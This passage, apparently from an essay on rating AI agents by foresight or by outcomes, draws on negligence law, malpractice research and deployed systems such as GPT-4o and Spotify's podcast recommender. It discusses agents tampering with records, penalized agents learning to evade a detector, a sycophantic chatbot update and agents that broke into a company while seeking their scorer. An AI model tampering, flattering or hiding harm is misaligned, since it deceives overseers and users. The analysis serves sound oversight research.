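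The ratio $c/k$ replaces $rc\sigma^2$. If tampering is as hard as real work, with $c=k=1$, the best share is 0.5 and the surplus is 0.25, the same as with risk aversion. If tampering is ten times easier, the best share falls to about 0.09 and the surplus to about 0.05. The surplus accounts for the effort wasted on tampering but not for any harm from Hugh believing the record.

Human agents behave this way too. American rules once required fund managers to disclose their holdings every six months, and Prat describes how managers could readjust them just before and after the date, which the industry calls window dressing. But a doctor who falsifies records risks her licence, and many people wouldn't do it even without that risk. In the Karnataka trial, some of the evidence also came from mothers' answers, which the providers didn't write. Nothing in a training procedure discourages falsification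 unless the developer adds it, and the procedure can try far more ways of improving a record than 53 providers could in a year. Results from contracts therefore probably understate the danger of output-based rewards for trained systems.

Tampering may also respond less smoothly than the model predicts. Arthur does a little real work and a little tampering because each gets harder the more he does of it. A system with a fixed number of steps and no aversion to effort is more like the roofer who doesn't mind how he divides his eight hours. It puts every step wherever the rating rises most, so a small change in the weights can switch it entirely from honest work to tampering.

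The argument against judging actions applies to approval-directed agents better than the argument about risk does. Under foresight ratings, such an agent maximizes its overseer's opinion of its action, which is close to what Prat's manager and Prendergast's worker do. Hugh could protect himself against yes men by keeping his impression secret until Arthur had reported. Secrecy works less well in training, because a system can learn what raters tend to think from thousands of their ratings.

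Prat's remedy of hiding the action and judging only the consequence is much riskier with such a system, because in his model the principal always sees correctly whether the agent succeeded. If the fund manager could disguise every failure as a success, investors who saw only results would have the same confidence in him whatever he bought, and he would have no reason to follow his hunches. Their only remaining evidence would be records of his trades.

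## How law and medicine judge decisions apart from results

Hugh can agree terms with Arthur before any work begins, whereas a court usually examines a decision only after it has turned out badly, when the outcome is already known. Under a negligence rule, a person who harms someone pays only if he took less care than a reasonable person would have taken with the information available at the time. The verdict is therefore supposed to be a foresight rating, even though it comes afterwards. Strict liability works like a hindsight rating, because the person pays even if he was careful.

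### A barge with nobody aboard

In January 1944 the barge Anna C lay at a pier in New York with a cargo of flour. A tug's crew adjusted her mooring lines while moving other barges, and she broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull. Two tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had left the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak and she sank. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Judge Learned Hand (1947) had to decide whether her owner had been careless in leaving her unattended.

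Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability $P$ that the barge would break away, the size $L$ of the resulting loss, and the burden $B$ of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

$$B<PL$$

Hand gave no figures, so these are invented. Suppose a bargee costs the owner $10 a day and a sinking costs $50,000. The owner should keep him aboard if he lowers the daily chance of a sinking by more than 1 in 5,000. In a quiet harbour the reduction might be 1 in 10,000, worth $5 a day, so the owner may leave the barge empty. In a crowded wartime harbour it might be 1 in 1,000, worth $50 a day. Hand found that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during working hours, and left the owner to bear a third of the loss.

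Hand relied only on facts that the owner could have known beforehand, such as the short January days and the constant movement of barges. But whoever estimates $P$ in court knows that the barge sank. If that knowledge raises the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a sensible decision to save $10 is judged negligent. The jurors who judged the city's drawbridge after the flood may have made this mistake.

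### Careful drivers who drive too much

Negligence has another limit, even if courts estimate every probability correctly. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) showed that the rule controls how carefully people act but not how often. A driver who takes due care is never liable for an accident, so he ignores the remaining risk to pedestrians when he decides how far to drive.

Suppose a driver can make five trips a week, worth $10, $8, $6, $4 and $2 to him after all his costs, including the cost of driving carefully. Each careful trip still causes pedestrians an average of $3 in harm. Under negligence he makes all five trips, which are worth $30 to him and cost pedestrians $15, for a net gain of $15. Under strict liability he pays the $3 per trip himself and gives up the $2 trip, for a net gain of $28 − $12 = $16.

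*Negligence and Insufficient Activity* points out that courts look at how fast a defendant drove and not how much he drove, though in principle they could ask whether an extra trip was worth making.

Strict liability has the reverse problem when victims can also reduce the risk. Careful pedestrians who receive full compensation have no reason to walk less. Shavell proved that no rule based only on the two parties' care and the harm done can get both activity levels right, because each party would have to bear the whole loss. He therefore favours strict liability where restraining the injurer's activity matters more than restraining the victim's. American courts generally impose it only when the activity is dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, accepts the first condition but rejects the second, since a common activity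 can be just as dangerous.

Hugh has the same problem if he rates only how carefully Arthur takes each step. Suppose Arthur can send messages to suppliers, and each careful message has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking Hugh's bank details. Every message gets a good mark, but after 10,000 messages the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. Hugh can avoid this by including the remaining risk in his forecast and comparing each message with sending nothing. This is still a foresight rating, but it covers more than most courts examine.

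### What a competent doctor would have done

Jurors would struggle to estimate the burden and benefit of a surgical precaution, so courts have relied on the medical profession's own judgement. In the leading English case, *Bolam* (1957), a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy given without a muscle relaxant. Medical opinion was divided on whether his doctors should have used one. Under the *Bolam* test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what he did as proper, even if other doctors disagree.

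This test removes much of the result's influence, because the accepted practice existed before the patient was harmed. It also protects a bad practice that enough doctors share. In *Bolitho* (1997) the House of Lords added that a court may reject expert opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis, though judges seldom do so.

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court stopped applying the *Bolam* test to advice about risks. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which meant a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal delivery. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Informed consent*, her doctor did not routinely mention this risk because she thought grave harm to the baby was very unlikely and expected women who knew of the risk to choose a caesarean. The baby was born with severe disabilities. The court held that doctors must take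 reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should know that this patient would.

Montgomery's doctor did something close to what Arthur does when he leaves the drawbacks out of a proposal. A patient's consent is a foresight rating, and it means little if the person seeking it controls what the patient knows. The *Montgomery* duty concerns the information the patient receives before deciding, so a doctor can breach it even if the delivery goes well. But to win damages, a patient must also show that a proper warning would have prevented the harm. The court must then decide what she would have chosen, after she has learned how the delivery went.

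Doctors still decide which alternatives are worth mentioning. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court found that a cardiologist was not negligent when she did not discuss anti-inflammatory drugs with a man who later died of a cardiac arrest. She had not thought them appropriate, because he was not in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. A responsible body of medical opinion supported her. The court feared that a duty to mention every possible treatment would confuse patients and encourage defensive medicine.

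Courts in the United States traditionally judged doctors by customary practice. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, argues that this standard threatens doctors who adopt sound new methods early and protects those who keep using obsolete ones. University physicians told him it was safer to "stay in the pack" than to abandon discredited treatments. He cites cancer specialists who were so sure of radical mastectomy that they delayed trials of it for decades. In a 1932 case about tugs without working radios, Judge Learned Hand refused to let custom protect shipowners, because a whole trade may be slow to adopt new devices.

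Evidence from American states suggests that doctors follow the standard they expect courts to apply. In a 2013 study, Michael Frakes examined states that switched from comparing doctors with local colleagues to comparing them with doctors nationwide. The gap between those states' use of various treatments and the national average shrank by 30–50%, but patients' health did not measurably change.

The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes influential summaries of the law, approved a new medical malpractice standard in 2024. It defines reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent" among similar providers in similar circumstances. Under this standard, juries may find that a common practice falls short. The abstract reproduced in the American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) includes a warning to physicians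 that many courts will continue to rely heavily on prevailing practice for now.

If Hugh rated repairs by customary practice, he would reject the coating as long as few roofers used it, but he would also reject the sound new membrane. If he instead asked what competent roofers would approve, he might accept the membrane, provided that some of them understood it.

### Directors and police officers

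Courts give company directors more protection than they give doctors. Under the business judgment rule, judges in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder overcomes that presumption, the court does not review whether the decision was wise.

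The rule exists partly because good business decisions often fail. Suppose a company can invest $1 million in each of ten projects, and each has a 20% chance of returning $10 million. Each project has an expected profit of $1 million, but about eight of the ten will lose everything. Directors who had to pay for the failures would turn down all ten projects.

Directors can also lose their protection after a good result. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union sold the company for $55 a share, about 48% above the market price. But they approved the sale at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute presentation and without reading the agreement, and the Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent. A year later, the state's legislature allowed companies to exempt directors from paying damages for such carelessness. A court that looks only at preparation gives directors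 a reason to buy expert reports mainly to show that they consulted someone. Shareholders then bear the cost of those reports as well as the losses from honest mistakes.

Police officers must often decide within seconds. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), a diabetic man having an insulin reaction hurried out of a shop because the queue was too long. An officer found this suspicious and stopped him, and the man suffered a broken foot and other injuries before the police learned that nothing had happened in the shop. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that judges must assess force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, so the man's innocence, which the officers discovered only later, could not make their force unreasonable.

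Some lower courts went further and considered only the moment of danger. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), officer Roberto Felix had stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. Barnes began to drive away, and Felix jumped onto the car's doorsill. Two seconds later he fired the first of two shots, and Barnes died. The lower courts looked only at those two seconds, when Felix was clinging to a moving car and could reasonably have feared for his life. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach, holding that judges must consider everything relevant that led up to the shooting, including the reason for the stop and what each man had done.

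*Barnes* had judges consider more of the events leading up to the use of force, but kept the rule that they assess force on the facts the officer knew at the time. A concurrence by four justices repeated the warning in *Graham* against the "20/20 vision of hindsight". The court did not decide how far it should count against an officer that he created the danger himself. Felix had argued that an officer who makes a mistake does not lose his right to defend himself.

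Overseers of agents face the same unsettled question. Suppose Arthur removes the tiles above the bedroom just before a storm, then proposes an expensive emergency repair. If Hugh rates only the repair, he approves it, because the bedroom will otherwise flood. If he also considers how the emergency arose, he can mark Arthur down without knowing how the repair turned out. Myopic training gives the tile removal no credit for the later approval, but that helps only if Hugh rates the removal badly when Arthur proposes it.

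### How results count as evidence

Even under negligence law, some results are strong evidence of carelessness. This doctrine is called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". An English court used the phrase in an 1863 case about a barrel of flour that fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. He could not say what had gone wrong inside, but barrels rarely fall out of windows when people handle them properly.

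A bad result is stronger evidence of carelessness the more often it follows carelessness than care. Suppose 5% of surgical teams are careless, and that they leave a sponge inside one patient in 1,000, compared with one in 100,000 for careful teams. If a patient is found to have a sponge inside them, the probability that the team was careless is about 84%. Suppose also that 12% of a careless team's bypass patients die, compared with 8% of a careful team's. A death raises the probability of carelessness only from 5% to about 7%, so it doesn't justify a finding against the team, as the sponge does.

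A patient injured while unconscious may not know who made the mistake. Mark Hall, one of the restatement's drafters, explains that courts accept proof that someone on the surgical team was probably at fault. In effect, the whole team is responsible unless evidence shows who made the mistake, so members who weren't at fault have a reason to speak up. Hall also quotes a note in which the drafters say that many bad outcomes come from poorly designed systems or several mistakes together. In those cases, even a reliable inference from the result can lead to blaming the wrong person.

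### Claims without negligence, and negligence without claims

Courts rarely see careless decisions that turned out well, because only injured people have a reason to sue, and few of them do. In 1991 Russell Localio and colleagues published a study of about 30,000 patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984. Reviewers found that negligent care had injured 280 of the patients, and eight of those 280 had filed malpractice claims. The other 39 of the sample's 47 claims came from patients whose records, in the reviewers' opinion, showed no negligent injury.

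On these raw counts, 2.9% of patients with a negligent injury filed a claim, compared with 0.13% of the others. A claim was about 22 times as likely after a negligent injury, but the other group was so much larger that it filed most of the claims. A hospital that judged its doctors by claims would miss most of the careless ones and blame many careful ones.

In 1996, Troyen Brennan and colleagues reported on 46 closed claims from the New York study. Patients received money in 5 of the 9 where reviewers had found negligence, and in 10 of the 24 where they had found no injury from treatment. Permanent disability was the only significant predictor of payment. These numbers are small, and a 2006 study of 1,452 closed claims by David Studdert and colleagues was more reassuring. Patients received money in 73% of the claims where reviewers found that an error had caused an injury, and in 28% where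 they found an injury but no error.

Trials seem to favour doctors. Peters reports that patients win only about half of the jury trials that independent medical experts think they should win. He concludes that jurors who can't choose between opposing experts find for the doctor. The jurors in the flood experiment were much harsher on the city, so hindsight may matter less when the defendant is a doctor with good lawyers and expert witnesses.

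The reviewers in these studies also read records that described the injury. The experiment with anaesthetists suggests that knowing about the injury makes reviewers more critical of the care, particularly when the harm is permanent. If so, the New York figure of 280 is too high by an unknown amount.

### Defensive medicine

Doctors who expect to be judged by bad outcomes may order tests to protect themselves. In 2005 Studdert and colleagues published a survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialities with a high risk of lawsuits. Of these, 93% said they practised defensive medicine, and 42% had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up risky procedures. But these doctors faced high insurance costs and had reason to describe the problem as serious.

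Studies of doctors' behavior find a smaller effect. In 1996 Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan reported that laws limiting malpractice payments cut hospital spending on elderly heart patients by 5–9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. In a 2019 study, Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared active-duty American soldiers treated in military hospitals, who could not sue for negligence, with their families, who could. Immunity from lawsuits lowered spending on hospital stays by about 5%, again with no measurable harm to patients. But Daniel Waxman and colleagues found in 2014 that after three states made it much harder to sue emergency doctors, the doctors hardly changed how often they ordered scans or admitted patients.

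The doctors who gave up risky procedures show a limit of Shavell's result for drivers. The driver enjoys the whole benefit of his trip, so making him pay for the harm leads him to drive the right amount. But a surgeon's patients receive most of the benefit of an operation, so if she had to pay for every death, she would turn away patients whom an operation would help, unless her fees rose to cover the risk. Arthur will likewise prefer easy roofs if Hugh marks him down for every leak but gives him no extra credit for a difficult roof.

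### Keeping the ending out of the file

Hospitals can remove everything after the moment of decision from a patient's file, as developers can with an agent's log, and mix the file with those of patients who recovered. A lung cancer screening programme at the Mayo Clinic, reported in 1983, shows why the mixing matters. Doctors re-examined earlier X-rays from 50 patients with tumours in the outer part of the lung. They could see the tumour on 45 of those X-rays, although readers had not reported it at the time. Experts will find a tumour easily when they know where it grew, but they have the same task as the original reader when the old X-ray is mixed with a hundred ordinary ones.

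Hiding the outcome from reviewers removes its influence but does not make them agree. Peters puts the usual rate of disagreement between physician reviewers at 25–30%. Few studies have directly tested blinded review in real malpractice disputes. In a 2012 experiment, Christopher Robertson and David Yokum found that mock jurors considered medical experts more credible when the experts did not know which side had hired them. This differs from hiding the outcome, but it suggests that a party might gain from paying for blinded review.

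Another approach is to collect reports of mistakes without punishing the people who make them. American pilots can report safety problems to a confidential programme run by NASA. Pilots who report within ten days usually avoid a penalty for unintentionally breaking a rule, though the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The programme receives many reports, but its effect on safety is hard to measure, because an increase may mean that pilots are making more mistakes or that they are reporting more of them.

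Hospitals have had less success. In 2011 David Classen and colleagues compared three ways of detecting harm to patients, using a sample of 795. A detailed review of the patients' records found 354 harmful events, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had recorded four. Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of hospital units found that better-led units reported more medication errors, apparently because their nurses felt safer admitting them. Rewarding units for low error counts would therefore have favored those where nurses were less willing to report errors.

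Records made at the time prevent people from rewriting their reasons after they learn the result, but the records' accuracy depends on whoever makes them. In 1989 Richard Cook and colleagues compared anaesthetists' handwritten blood pressure charts with automatic recordings of the same operations and found fewer extreme readings in the handwritten charts.

Automatic recording also has limits. In Washington, D.C., David Yokum and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,000 police officers to work with or without body cameras and found no detectable effect on the use of force or on complaints. Other experiments found that viewers judge an officer's actions as less intentional when they watch footage from his body camera instead of a dashboard camera, probably because he hardly appears in it. A log from Arthur's own equipment might favour him in the same way, even if every entry is true.

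### Paying for harm and hiding it

Under strict liability, a court does not need to review decisions. Suppose a firm can spend $60 on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $1,000 injury from 10% to 2%. The precaution saves $80 in expected damages, so the firm buys it even if no judge has heard of it. Strict liability can therefore reward a method that customary practice would discourage, such as Hugh's unfamiliar membrane.

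Now suppose that the firm can hide an injury for $20, and that this works 90% of the time. Each injury then costs the firm an average of $20 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $120. The precaution saves only 0.08 × $120 = $9.60, so the firm stops buying it and hides the injuries instead. To make hiding an injury more expensive than paying for it, a court would have to charge more than $9,800 for each hidden injury it discovered, nearly ten times the harm.

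Negligence claims also depend on somebody discovering the harm, so concealment can defeat them too. But the firm gains less from concealment under a negligence rule, because a firm that has taken the precaution owes nothing and has nothing to hide. Courts can hold a discovered lie against whoever told it. In the Anna C case, the bargee had made up a story about his absence, and Hand treated it as evidence that he had no excuse.

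Hugh could likewise give Arthur a very low rating whenever he catches a false record. To set the right penalty, he would need to know how often Arthur escapes detection, and he can't count the cases he missed. Training also changes that rate. Uesato and colleagues found that their penalized agents learned to evade the detector.

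## What deployed AI systems show

Deployed AI systems provide the weakest evidence about the effects of foresight and hindsight ratings. Courts give reasons for their verdicts, and hospitals have let researchers read thousands of patient files, but companies publish much less about how they rate and train their AI systems. They usually publish after an embarrassment or a success. Outsiders also can't repeat the training with one signal changed.

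### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the chatbot began to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that it endorsed harmful and delusional statements. OpenAI had recognized the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

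OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once. Some measure whether answers are correct or safe, and others measure whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users can rate an answer as soon as they have read it, so most of these ratings are probably foresight ratings, though someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can try it before rating.

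The same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that the users' ratings probably made the shift toward flattery larger.

An invented example shows how several harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.6 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up a share $w$ of the reward, the flattering answer wins when

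$$0.5+0.4w>0.7-0.1w$$

or $w>0.4$. Three changes that each raise the share by 0.04 from a starting point of 0.30 would bring it to 0.42. A developer who tested each change alone would see a share of 0.34 and a candid model.

OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. It gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers shown side by side, and how much they used it. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

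The episode is consistent with the experiments in which Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated users' feedback. It can't show how much the new signal contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no version of the update without that signal. It also doesn't show that hindsight ratings would have worked better. The first people to notice a problem were testers who judged the answers without waiting for consequences, so the episode supports using better judges in advance at least as much as it supports waiting.

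In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term user satisfaction heavy weight. Neither of its two accounts explains how it would measure that satisfaction or reports any results from doing so.

### What users click and what they say they want

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or podcasts each user sees, raise the same question about timing. Developers commonly train them to predict whether a user will click on an item or try it briefly. These signals arrive within seconds and in enormous numbers, but a user may click on an item and not be glad to have seen it.

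*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking chose.

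The researchers also explored ranking posts by users' stated preferences, which reduced angry, partisan and hostile content but may have favoured posts that agreed with users' existing views. An overseer who asks people what they want may therefore get a different kind of flattery. The study shows that the choice of question matters. It doesn't test when to ask, because it compares two signals about a feed's content and neither depends on what happened to users weeks later.

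### Spotify's sixty-day signal

Spotify, the audio streaming company, has published live tests of a much later signal. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, changed how the company recommends podcasts that a user has never tried. The old method picked the show the user was most likely to start. The new one ranked shows by

$$\text{chance of a first listen}\times(1+\text{expected return days})$$

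where a return day is any of the next 59 days on which the user comes back to the show. Suppose one podcast has a 10% chance of a first listen and brings its listeners back on two days, while another has a 6% chance and brings them back on nine. The first scores 0.3 and the second 0.6, so the new method recommends the podcast that fewer people will try.

In the first live test, users in twelve markets each received one recommendation on the app's home screen, and the researchers followed their listening for 60 days. The old and new methods, along with two variants of the new one, chose the same show for about 37% of users. Among the rest, fewer people tried the show when the new method chose it, but people who got the new method's choice spent 81% more minutes on the recommended show than those who got the old method's, and listened to it on 32% more days. The median listener's minutes also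 rose by more than 80%, so the gain didn't come from just a few heavy listeners.

A second test lasted nine weeks and changed one row of recommendations that users saw whenever they opened the home screen. By the eighth week, users who got the new method were listening to 1.7% more podcast minutes across the whole app. The number of users who had found a show they kept listening to rose by 5.4%. These gains took many weeks to develop, so a shorter test would have underestimated them.

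The researchers credited each recommendation only with later listening to the recommended podcast. Counting everything the user heard in the following 60 days would have been more complete, but they calculate that detecting a difference of the same size would then have required more than 120,000 times as much data. They compare this to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. A developer who wanted to credit one chatbot answer with a user's happiness two months later would face the same problem, without an equivalent of the podcast to narrow the outcome.

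### Forecasting the late signal

Spotify could not tell whether listeners would stay with a new podcast until 60 days after they found it, and until then it used a fixed estimate that ignored the show's content. Hugh faces the same problem when he waits for spring. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) replaced the wait with a forecast that improves with data on whether listeners come back. The model learns from the complete histories of older shows how the first days of listening relate to the total.

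In simulations with Spotify data, a system that looked only at whether people returned the next day kept making poor choices. One that waited for the full 60-day result learned little for two months. A system that updated its forecast every day did nearly as well as a hypothetical one that saw all 60 days of results immediately. When the researchers removed what the model had learned from older shows, the daily-updating system lost most of its advantage and did about as well as the one that waited.

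Spotify's live test compared the forecast with the earlier 60-day method, which already aimed at long-term listening. For recently released shows, each recommendation that users saw led to over 50% more days of listening, although the app recommended new shows about as often as before. Across all shows, the increase was 7%, and first listens fell slightly. Spotify tested the forecast in other parts of the app and then released it to all users.

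These large randomized tests are much better evidence than the account of one ChatGPT update. But Spotify's own researchers ran them, and companies are more likely to publish methods that work. Both tests also measured success by listening, so a listener who returns to a podcast out of habit and regrets the time counts the same as one who loves it. Even a delayed signal can therefore misrepresent what people value.

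The podcast system also had few ways to distort its result. Like the chatbots in the simulated shop, it could choose what to offer but couldn't directly change the record of what people did next. It could still affect that record indirectly, because other recommendations may bring a listener back to the same show, which counts as a return day. Maystre and colleagues describe their method as one round of the textbook procedure for finding the best long-run policy. If Spotify repeated the rounds, the system might come to recommend more of the shows that the app is good at reminding people about. The tests don't show whether this happened.

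### Asking again after the advice

Several papers from 2026 propose collecting later judgements from chatbot users. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension, BITE, that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends and again when they open an email that seems related, such as a hotel booking after a conversation about a trip. The second prompt shows the original exchange and asks whether they would now rate it differently. BITE also requests permission to share their browsing history between the two ratings.

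Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and users rated 71 of them again, on average 44 hours later. Users changed their rating of the chatbot's trustworthiness in 40 cases and lowered it in 32 of those. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy had been repealed.

The study shows that a developer can collect such ratings, but it gives little evidence of how large the change would be elsewhere. Only one of the five qualities, trust, had a statistically significant average change ($p=0.045$). If nothing had changed and the five tests were independent, at least one result this strong would appear about one time in five. Asking whether users would change a rating may also encourage them to change it. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate better-informed judgement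 from hindsight bias, and they measured no objective results.

The second ratings are also a selected sample. BITE obtained no second rating for 61% of the conversations, partly because it looked for consequences only in Gmail. Advice that a user ignored, or followed without receiving an email, might leave no trace there. A chatbot trained on such a sample would learn only from the consequences the software detected, and a developer would have to monitor more of what users do to improve coverage.

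Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should offer at least one optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being. The training would reward results such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals. Users could choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks problems through with them or challenges them, and they could overrule its objections. According to the paper, developers rarely do this because they seldom learn whether a conversation helped with the problem that prompted it, and they can't easily turn follow-ups into a frequent training signal. Companies that charge by usage also lose money if the best result is that the user needs less help.

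A user's later regret is a better target than an immediate thumbs-up if the user learns how the advice turned out. But a chatbot that talks to someone for months could persuade them that a ruinous career change was a period of growth.

Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, call for measures of how people change as they use chatbots, datasets that follow users over long periods, and training methods that reduce the harms these reveal. They discuss estimating users' psychological states from what they write instead of sending questionnaires, but warn that such estimates are weak approximations unless researchers validate them properly. Using the estimates as a reward would add another problem, because the chatbot's replies influence what the user writes. A chatbot could raise its reward by getting a lonely user to write more cheerfully without making them less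 lonely.

BITE doesn't train a model on the ratings it collects, and the other two papers argue for research and products that don't yet exist. There seem to be no published results from a deployed chatbot that its developer trained on hindsight ratings. The shopping study by Liang and colleagues comes closest. A developer may have tried the method without publishing it, so the lack of published results is weak evidence about whether it works.

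### Agents that looked for the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly motivated by learning how the test was scored. Either rewards for results or foresight ratings could encourage this motivation, since an agent benefits from understanding whatever scores it in training, whether a program or a rater.

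Developers also combine several reward signals, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o, and an agent may carry habits from one kind of training into another. To identify the cause, researchers would need to train otherwise identical agents on different kinds of rating and see which ones looked for the scorer. The MONA experiments compared agents this way, but only on small tasks.
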